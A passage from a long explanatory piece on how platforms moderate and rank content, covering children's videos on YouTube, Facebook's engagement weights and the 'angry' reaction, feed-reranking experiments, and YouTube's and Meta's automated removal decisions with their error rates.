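Autoplay also gives the software more chances to recommend an unsuitable video. If a share q of recommendations is unsuitable and the mistakes are independent, the chance of seeing at least one unsuitable video in n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If one video in 200 is unsuitable, that chance is 0.5% for a child who watches one video and about 10% for a child who watches 20. At 20 videos a day, it is about 95% over a month.

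### The cartoon videos of 2017

In 2017, press reports drew attention to YouTube videos that put Spider-Man, Peppa Pig or Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* into violent or sexual scenes, an affair that became known as Elsagate. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues later studied how the videos had spread, using about 4,800 videos that people had labelled (*Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, 2019).

Software that relied on descriptions could not easily distinguish disturbing videos from suitable ones. Among videos connected with Elsagate searches, 83% of those with "spiderman" in the title were disturbing, but blocking the word would have hidden the harmless ones too. The two groups overlapped even more in their tags, the keywords uploaders add to help people find a video. Disturbing videos also had a higher share of likes than suitable ones, which the researchers took as a sign of manipulation. A recommender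 that treats likes as approval would have promoted these videos whether the likes were fake or came from toddlers tapping the screen.

In November 2017, Wright set out YouTube's response in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*. YouTube had closed more than 50 channels in a week, including Toy Freaks, a series of skits that had 8.5 million subscribers, according to Tubefilter (2017). It began to age-restrict videos that combined family characters with mature themes, and it used software to find suspicious videos and pass them to human reviewers. It had also removed advertising from 3.5 million videos since June, which took away a financial reason to make them. In December, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, set a goal in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* of having more than 10,000 people across Google work on content that might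 break its rules.

Wright admitted that some cases were hard. A video of an adult dressed as a children's character might have been filmed at a comics convention and meant for other adults. Software can recognise the costume, but the reviewer has to decide who the video is for.

### Following recommendations from a children's search

Papadamou and colleagues also simulated a toddler who clicks at random. Their program searched for a children's term, picked one of the top ten results and followed random recommendations for ten steps, repeating this 100 times for each term. When the terms came from Elsagate searches with the inappropriate words removed, 3.5% of the runs reached a video that the researchers' classifier labelled inappropriate. For other children's searches, the figure was 1.3%. People often quote only the 3.5%.

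Inappropriate recommendations also came in clusters. In the Elsagate-related set, about 0.6% of the recommendations attached to appropriate videos led to inappropriate ones, compared with 3.3% for inappropriate videos, a rate about five times as high.

Both headline figures are probably too low. The classifier used each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, but not its footage. When the researchers checked the 338 videos it had flagged during the walks, about 286 were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the roughly 177,000 it had passed, and 1.6%, or about five, were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it found. Because this estimate is based on only five videos, the true number missed could be anywhere between about 1,000 and 7,000, but even the lower figure would make the risk several times what the study reported.

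The people who labeled the videos agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60. Their instructions were to label a video as disturbing if it was aimed at toddlers and deserved a rating of PG or higher, a standard many parents would find strict. The study covered only the main YouTube site because YouTube gave researchers no tool for collecting videos from YouTube Kids.

### Accounts set to age 13

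A more recent audit concerns teenagers. Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, published in March in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, created 20 accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube's short-video feed, Shorts. They set half to age 13 and half to age 18. Each account went through 300 videos at about 20 seconds each, and the researchers labelled the harmful ones. (The abstract gives a total of 3,000 videos, but 20 accounts with 300 each would make 6,000.)

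On YouTube, 15% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds' accounts that only scrolled were harmful, compared with about 8% for 18-year-olds' accounts. The younger accounts met their first harmful video after three minutes on average. The study's other accounts cast doubt on whether YouTube recommends more harmful videos to children than to adults. Four of them also scrolled through 100 YouTube videos before searching for anything, and 7% of those videos were harmful for both ages. Chance could explain much of the gap, since each group had only two accounts. More accounts would make the comparison more reliable. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), for example, used 396 profiles.

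Nearly all the harm was of low severity, a level that included political stand-up comedy and podcast parodies. Adults made every judgement. A second person checked the videos that the first had flagged but not those the first had passed, so the procedure could correct false alarms but not misses. The researchers also chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings, to imitate a child with little supervision, so the study did not test how well the stricter settings work.

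### AI-generated videos for small children

The newest worry about younger children is "AI slop", cheap AI-generated video made in bulk. In February 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Lajka's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* describes a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Many of the channels claimed to be educational, and none of the clips lasted much more than 30 seconds.

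Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common these videos are. Starting from a video by the popular children's channel CoComelon, Lajka found that more than 40% of the videos in one 15-minute session appeared to contain AI-generated visuals, but the session may have included only a few dozen videos. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay cited the 40% as if it applied generally. Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reports that 20% of YouTube videos are slop, but this figure comes from one new account created by the video-editing company Kapwing, where 104 of the first 500 videos shown were slop.

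After the newspaper sent its examples, YouTube stopped five channels from earning advertising revenue, blocked them from YouTube Kids, and removed three realistic-looking AI videos from the app. Human review worked in these cases, but only after reporters had found the examples. YouTube has also closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, and some people who make their own videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too (Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*).

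In April, Fairplay and more than 200 organisations and experts asked YouTube to ban AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids. They also wanted labels on all AI content and a way for parents to switch it off. YouTube requires labels only for realistic AI videos, which leaves out most cartoons, and many of the viewers can't read. YouTube said it was working on labels for YouTube Kids. McClure (2026) reports in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that it still allows AI videos that follow its rules. Its parent company, Google, also has money at stake, because Google's AI Futures Fund had recently invested $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes children's videos with AI.

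A ban on AI-generated videos would be a rule that a service could apply without judging a video's quality, provided it could detect AI. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, argued at the Brookings event that what matters is whether people designed a video around children's development, not whether they used AI. His test comes closer to what parents care about, but it is a standard, and someone has to watch the video to apply it. The evidence of harm is also still limited. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist, told the Times that such videos may be harmful "but we need more data".

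Software can do part of this judging. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, asked three people with backgrounds in child education to label the risks to preschool children in 605 AI-generated videos. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.75 on six broad kinds of risk and 0.50 on 26 narrower ones, where 1 would mean full agreement with the experts. Stronger models now exist. A small open model's score on the broad categories rose from 0.42 to 0.68 when it could consult the experts' written definitions.

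The researchers' own system, which queries a video repeatedly to find risks, mistook a cartoon pig's stiff walk for abnormal behaviour. It correctly detected a two-headed cat, which the experts counted as a risk. It is debatable whether such a cat harms a four-year-old, since picture books are full of impossible animals.

### What human selection costs

Since 2018, parents who don't trust the YouTube Kids filter have been able to choose collections picked by people, or a mode in which a child can watch only what a parent has approved.

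| | Who selects | Breadth | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered catalogue | Software, with reviewers checking some videos | Very wide, including recent uploads | Little per video, but parents have to notice and block what gets through |
| Hand-picked collections | Editors at YouTube or a partner organisation | As much as the editors have time to watch | Editors watch the videos and keep the collection current |
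| Parent-approved content | The parent | Only what the parent has found and approved | The parent may spend as long watching as the child does |

Few parents have time to watch every clip before their child does. Approving a whole channel is much quicker, but the parent then has to trust whatever the channel uploads next. That may be reasonable for an animation studio that releases a few videos a month, but it is much riskier for the AI channels that, according to Franz, can release thousands.

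The usual argument against human selection is scale. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies children's use of YouTube, says in Michigan Medicine's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches* that platforms with billions of hours of content can't have people review everything they suggest to children. This is true of an open catalogue, but a child needs far less. An editor who watches 1,600 hours of video a year and rejects half could still offer more than two hours a day for a year without a repeat, and every family could use the same selection. The main drawback is less variety, because a selection made for the average five-year-old may include nothing in Welsh and very little for a child with one narrow interest, such as cement mixers.

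Editors can also shape videos while they are being made. Lowenstein described how PBS Kids and Sesame Workshop, the maker of *Sesame Street*, set learning goals before anyone writes a script, then show unfinished material to children and change whatever confuses or bores them. This takes far more labour than choosing among finished videos, but it can produce good ones where none existed.

### One company's division of work

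SuperAwesome vets YouTube videos for companies that advertise to children. Grant (2026), a product manager there, writes that software alone rejects videos in languages the company doesn't support and channels that have posted nothing for six months. These are factual questions with clear answers. When a video is ambiguous, a person decides, and the software flags the moments that may be a problem and lists the reasons.

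However, the software also rejects, without human review, any video it classifies with high confidence as inappropriate for under-18s. Grant groups this with the low-risk decisions, but it is a judgement about suitability, and a high confidence score doesn't make it a technical one. The risk is low for advertisers, who lose little if the company rejects a harmless video, but the video's creator may lose income. Grant gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the software rejects harmless videos. She also describes the model as designed to look for risk, and this design may lead to mistakes like the one about the cartoon pig.

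### Three questions about one recommendation

People who argue about children's feeds often treat three questions as one: whether the viewer is a child, whether a video is unsafe for any child, and whether it is good for the particular child watching.

Whether the viewer is a child is mainly a technical question with a correct answer, although lawmakers choose the age that counts and checking a viewer's age can intrude on privacy. Eltaher and colleagues note that platforms mostly rely on the age users declare. One mother told the Times that her two-year-old had learned to scroll through Shorts on the mother's account, so YouTube presumably treated the toddler as an adult.

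Deciding whether a video is unsafe for any child takes both detection and interpretation. Software can find an injection in a cartoon, but a person has to decide what the scene means. YouTube removed an AI video in which animals were chased and changed colour after an injection, because it broke the child safety rules. But a cartoon that prepares a four-year-old for a vaccination would also show a needle. A service can settle many such cases in advance with a written policy and examples, then send the cases these don't cover to human reviewers.

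Families, or editors they trust, should decide whether a video is good for a particular child. Lowenstein recalled that as a boy he loved *The Dukes of Hazzard*, a television series with a lot of sexism. His mother let him watch it but asked him to stamp his foot or snap his fingers whenever he noticed a sexist remark. Even if a filter had measured the sexism accurately, blocking the programme in that household would have been a mistake.

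The child's own interests matter too. Michigan Medicine reports that many young children look for influencers, video games and funny videos instead of anything in a "child-friendly" category. If a catalogue leaves out those interests, children may go back to the main site. But what a small child watches is weak evidence of what the child cares about. Radesky explained at the Brookings event that young children have little control over their attention, so flashy and unfamiliar images attract them easily. A recommender that weights watch time heavily can treat this reaction as a preference. Asking a child what she would like to see more of would often give better evidence.

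### Explaining a feed to children and parents

Saldías (2024), in *Designing Child-Centered Content Exposure and Moderation*, proposes a system that would let families set the mix of values in a child's feed, but she has not tested it with families. In her example, the parents of Laura, who is 14, learn that her feed contains more and more videos about drinking. They need to know whether the videos encourage drinking or warn against it, which a count of the videos wouldn't show. The system would explain this in terms that parents without technical training could follow, and would give reasons when it judged a video appropriate or inappropriate.

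Laura would also get explanations of why some videos appear and others stay hidden, and she could influence the mix through her family. A useful explanation might be that a video appeared because she had searched for chemistry experiments and her parents had asked for more science, or that the system hid another because it made drinking look glamorous. She could then argue with her parents about the actual reason. Children who can't read would need simpler explanations, perhaps spoken aloud, and their parents would need the full version.

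Saldías deliberately limits the parents' control over Laura's feed, so that she could still come across possibilities they hadn't considered. This protects a teenager whose interests her parents dislike, but it leaves the designers to decide how much control parents have. Saldías also accepts that many parents have no time to adjust settings, so she suggests that schools could help and that the system should come with defaults that comply with local law. Most families would probably keep the defaults, so the people who wrote them would make most of the choices for those families.

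## Choosing what a feed should maximise: Facebook's ranking weights

Most adults probably keep a feed's defaults too. The most important default is the set of weights that determine how much a comment or a share counts compared with a like. In 2018 Facebook changed its weights to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed to American regulators in 2021 record how staff chose the weights, who could change them and what went wrong.

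### How a feed scores a post

People write about 400 million posts a day on X, formerly Twitter, and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A broad goal such as keeping users entertained is no help in deciding which post to show next, so platforms predict particular actions instead. For each viewer and each post, the software estimates the chance that the viewer will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

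score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + w_angry × P(angry) + …

Facebook puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed. In an invented example, Maria opens Facebook, and the top post could be either a friend's photos of a school play or an article attacking the town council. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 30, as in Facebook's 2018 scale.

| | Like | "Angry" reaction | Comment | Score if "angry" counts 5 | Score if "angry" counts 0 |
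|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School play | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Council article | 5% | 8% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.35 |

With the "angry" weight at 5, the article scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.75 and comes first. With the weight at 0, it scores 0.35 and the photos come first. The order flips when the weight falls below about 1.9, even though the predictions about Maria stay the same.

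The predictions are the technical part, and engineers can check them. If the software gives an 8% chance of an angry reaction to each of 100 articles, Maria should react angrily to about eight. Engineers can't check the weight this way because, like a removal threshold, it contains a value judgement, in this case about whether Maria's anger is a reason to show her more articles like the ones that angered her.

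Evidence can still inform the weights once a company has chosen a goal for them to serve. If it wants people to write more posts, it can measure how much a comment encourages them to do so compared with a like, and set the weights accordingly, but somebody still has to decide that more posts are worth having.

X now publishes its weights. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A 1% chance that a viewer will copy the link therefore adds as much to a post's score as a 40% chance of a like. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower the score.

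### Facebook's 2018 change

Throughout 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and staff feared they might eventually leave. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that he justified the change with research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being, and that he expected users to spend less time on the site. Internal documents show that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement. The two motives are compatible, since people may well leave a service that makes them feel worse.

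Staff had little more than a month to build the first version. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights they settled on for early 2018 were:

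| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 30) |
| Comment, message or reshare with at least a few words | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's comment was still worth 9 points, whether it was an insult or congratulations.

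Facebook could have taken some warning from the surveys. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw this as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with no added text five times the weight of a like. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the surveys looked quite limited, since the document mentioned no questions about the content of the posts and comments.

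The change worked by the company's main measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly raising the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. But a Facebook researcher who examined links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites found that links with more negative comments got more clicks.

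One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change in Facebook's ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but that "you use what works". These are the parties' own accounts, and parties that had become more negative had an obvious reason to blame the algorithm. Data from outside the company are no more conclusive. Nieman Lab describes a report by the tracking company NewsWhip, about 14 months after the change, in which articles on abortion, religion and guns did well and "angry" reactions dominated many pages, but such articles might have risen without the change. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The documents are good evidence that the weights rewarded hostility, but much weaker evidence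 of how far they changed politics.

### Four weights for anger

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) made the "angry" emoji the best-known part of the story. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objects that Facebook did not single out anger, since it gave all five new emoji the same weight. Engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger response than a like, but they did not ask whether the response was a good one.

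In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. People used the emoji about 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 3% as many points as likes. They therefore had little influence on the ranking of the average post, but a large influence on posts that drew many of them.

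Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 4 in 2018, then to 1.5 and finally to 0 in 2020. Staff had proposed a larger cut in 2019, but the company dropped the worldwide version at the last minute because it would have meant treating some emotions differently from others. That concern had some merit. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another noted that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. When the choice had narrowed to 0 or 0.5, staff asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable", according to Metz.

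After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, raising "love" and "sad" to 2 and ignoring single-character comments, so the cut to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement.

Zuckerberg made the decisions on larger changes. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already removed the boost for civic and health information, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The proposal to reduce harm therefore depended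 on its effect on MSI, a metric Facebook had introduced two years earlier to improve people's well-being.

Facebook said that such problems are unavoidable and that it keeps correcting them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team works to limit this. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", that the company had run three tests before launch, and that it continually updates the formula. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares for political posts.

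### Why reviewing single posts could not fix this

A moderator who examined the Polish party's attacks would probably have left them up, and rightly, because criticising an opponent breaks no rule. The harm came from the proportion of attacks in people's feeds, which nobody can see by looking at one post. If a moderator removed the top post, the post ranked next by the same formula would replace it, and the party would still have a reason to write more posts like the one removed.

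Facebook also tried cutting the scores of posts that its software classified as harmful, often by half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still rank first after the score was halved. The formula's other weights could also easily override such a penalty, since live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts.

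Judging individual posts still provides evidence about the weights. Facebook learned what was wrong with the "angry" reaction by checking which kinds of posts attracted it, but it responded by changing the reaction's weight across all posts.

### What users say they want

One alternative to engagement is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten chosen by the ranking algorithm and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated each tweet without knowing which set it came from.

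The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18.

The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the list became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. However, this tie-break added the researchers' own goal to the users' wishes. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to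 choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, and they measured reactions at a single moment.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 Americans with how important they considered 19 values, such as caring and tradition. The accounts people chose to follow tended to express their values (an average correlation of 0.30). The posts the algorithm then promoted from those accounts ran slightly against people's values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than Republicans (−0.04).

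Replies may explain part of this mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with, and X weights replies heavily. A feed that predicted replies perfectly would then show people more posts they disagree with. However, the evidence on individual behaviour comes from only 961 actions by 149 people, and the study did not test whether replies cause the mismatch.

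### Reranking real feeds

Other researchers have changed people's feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that reorder posts before they appear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

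People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Those who saw fewer also felt less angry while scrolling, though this effect had faded by the final survey. Engagement did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. People reposted 0.46% of posts in the feeds with fewer of these posts and 0.74% in the comparison group. That gap could be chance, but a company would want to investigate it.

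*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for up to six months. One promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that broke political stereotypes.

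Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' broader index of polarisation fell by a tiny amount, 0.027 standard deviations. The index was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could plausibly explain the fall, although the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. Knowledge of the news, well-being and support for political violence did not measurably change. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that a company can make its feed less divisive without losing much use.

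Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that broke stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which may have weakened every effect. Neither experiment could show the effects of changing everybody's feed, which could matter more because politicians and publishers would then have a reason to write different posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) gives a reason for caution about the whole approach. It reports an earlier experiment that substantially reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources but did not measurably change their attitudes.

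### Who could choose the objective

The easiest reform is to ask users whether posts are worthwhile and add a weight to the formula for the chance that a viewer would say yes. Few people answer surveys, so the software would have to predict most of the answers, as it already does for the formula's other inputs. The harder problem is that people answer for themselves. The users Milli and colleagues surveyed did not ask for fewer attacks on their opponents, and a survey about one's own feed is a poor way to measure how feeds affect a country.

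A citizen panel could consider those wider effects. A platform or regulator would pick users at random, give them evidence and time to argue, and ask them to recommend an objective. Ordinary people could choose between tested results, such as slightly less hostility in return for slightly less enjoyable feeds, even though they can't say whether a comment should be worth 15 likes or 30. Stray and colleagues used expert judges to pick three of their five rankings, and a panel could make that choice instead. It is less clear why a few dozen people should decide for everyone else, or how one panel could represent users in more than 100 languages.

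The objection to any such panel, or to a company acting on its own, is paternalism. Users who enjoy political fights did not ask for a calmer feed, and they might never find out they had been given one, since about three quarters of the people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed no effect on their experience. But engagement ranking isn't neutral either. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, switching on X's algorithmic feed made political opinions more conservative, and the effect lasted after people returned to a chronological feed (Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026)). This weakens the case for leaving the weights alone, but it doesn't give a platform the right to pick its users' politics. A goal that the platform announces and both parties accept is easier to defend than a secret one.

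Letting users set their own weights avoids most of the paternalism. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that reorders a feed by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, which lets Bluesky users see how their feed works and change it. But people who choose an angry feed still affect others through what they share. Controls also have to work as people expect. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this made Facebook show them more content like it.

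Outside auditors can check what a feed promotes, as Epstein and colleagues did without X's cooperation. Published code makes this easier. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) called an earlier release too "redacted" to be useful. In August 2026, X published far more, including the weights. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules so that spammers could not evade them.

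An auditor can only report the weights, and the company can still change them. In the code Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. By August 2026, on what was now X, it counted 10 times as much, and users had no vote on either figure.

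## Taking reviewers out: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2026

A reviewer who looks at an item can often correct the software's decision about whether to remove it, but no reviewer could have fixed Facebook's ranking weights one post at a time. YouTube and Meta have nevertheless taken many reviewers out of removal decisions. The Covid-19 pandemic forced YouTube to do this in the spring of 2020 by keeping its reviewers at home. Meta did it by choice in 2026, and says that LLMs now do the job better than people.

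### YouTube's choice in 2020

YouTube's reviewers normally cleared millions of videos every quarter that its software had flagged, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers at work during the pandemic, YouTube had to decide what to do with flagged videos that nobody could check.

YouTube let its software remove many more videos by itself, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube openly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently but that might endanger a child.

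YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* attributes 3.8 million of the removals to child safety, 3.2 million to spam and 1.7 million to nudity. About 42% of the removed videos had no views, so in many cases only the uploader could have noticed a mistake.

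Reviewers could find out more about doubtful videos, which had let YouTube put off judging whether missing a harmful video was worse than removing a harmless one. Without reviewers, YouTube had to either remove most doubtful videos or leave most of them up. It decided that missing a harmful video was worse, so in effect it lowered its threshold for removal.

YouTube also made wrongful removals less harmful. It normally issues strikes, which can add up to the loss of a channel, but it waived them for most videos removed without human review, issuing them only when it was very confident that a video broke the rules. This partly justifies the lower threshold. If waiving the strike makes a wrongful removal half as bad as a miss instead of equally bad, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33.

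### Why half the appeals succeeded

Appeals rose from about 166,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 325,000 in the second, and reinstatements rose from about 41,000 to 161,000. The overturn rate therefore went from roughly 25% to 50%.

Uploaders appealed only about 3% of the 11.4 million removals, and YouTube reinstated 1.4% of all the removed videos. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube made about 5.7 million mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But uploaders who received no strike had less reason to appeal, and those whose videos had no viewers might not have bothered. YouTube's account includes no random sample of removals that could settle the question.

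The change in the overturn rate is more informative than its level. Appeals and removals both roughly doubled, so uploaders were about as likely to challenge a removal as before, but a challenge was twice as likely to succeed. Unless different kinds of people had started appealing, the software was removing more harmless videos. YouTube had expected this, so it had assigned extra resources to appeals. Much of the checking that used to happen before a removal now happened afterwards, and only if the uploader appealed.

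YouTube treated its reduced use of human reviewers as an emergency measure. As reviewers returned, it assigned them where they would have the most impact. By the third quarter of 2022, the overturn rate had fallen to about 11%, though YouTube's policies and software had also changed by then.

### Meta's plan and its pace

Meta intends its change to last. In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as when to report someone to law enforcement.

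The change has happened faster than "over the next few years" suggests. By June, LLMs had replaced reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of requests for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, takes these figures from the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which also summarizes the Financial Times's reporting, says Meta had already replaced reviewers for half of requests in 2025.

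Meta may be replacing reviewers partly to save money. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the change could save billions of dollars and that, according to the Financial Times's informants, its main purpose is to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the aim is better quality. Saving money doesn't rule out better decisions, but it is a reason to look closely at the evidence of improvement.

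Some of that evidence is impressive. In early tests, Meta's systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also spotted a stolen account from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which, on its own, would look harmless to a reviewer.

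### What counts as a mistake

Meta says its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The figures come from internal tests. Infobae (2026) notes that the public accounts it consulted do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what Meta counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

The definition could change what the result means. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 reported posts, 200 of which break the rules. They find 150 of the violations, miss 50 and wrongly remove 20 harmless posts.

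| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 150 | 50 | 20 |
| Software, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | 165 | 35 | 17 |
| Software, if "mistakes" also includes misses | 165 | 35 | 26 |

If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the software is better in both respects. But if it also includes misses, the reviewers made 70 mistakes and the software made 61. The software's 61 mistakes were 35 misses and 26 wrongful removals, so the same headline would be true even though the software removed six more harmless posts than the reviewers did.

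Meta's wording fits the first definition better. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company says its systems make fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", and it lists the additional violations separately. If that reading is right, the software reduced both kinds of error at once, which YouTube could not do in 2020 by moving its threshold. Meta could settle the question by publishing the two error rates.

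### Who set the right answers

A test of moderation also needs a set of correct answers. Meta says that before it uses a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If these reviewers also supplied the answers for the 13% test, "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the software agreed with them more often than Meta's ordinary reviewers did.

That would be a real achievement, and it is believable. In the experiment on school meals and dress codes, models trained on people's verdicts became better at predicting verdicts. According to heise online, Meta's models were trained partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

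However, such a test can't detect mistakes that the experts and the software both make. Even after careful review, Meta sometimes misapplies its own rules, which is one reason it set up the Oversight Board. A stronger test would include posts that the Board or other outside specialists had judged independently.

It is also unclear which model produced the 13% figure. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models that perform equally well on average can make different mistakes, so Meta would have to repeat the tests after the switch and after any major update.

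### What an average can hide

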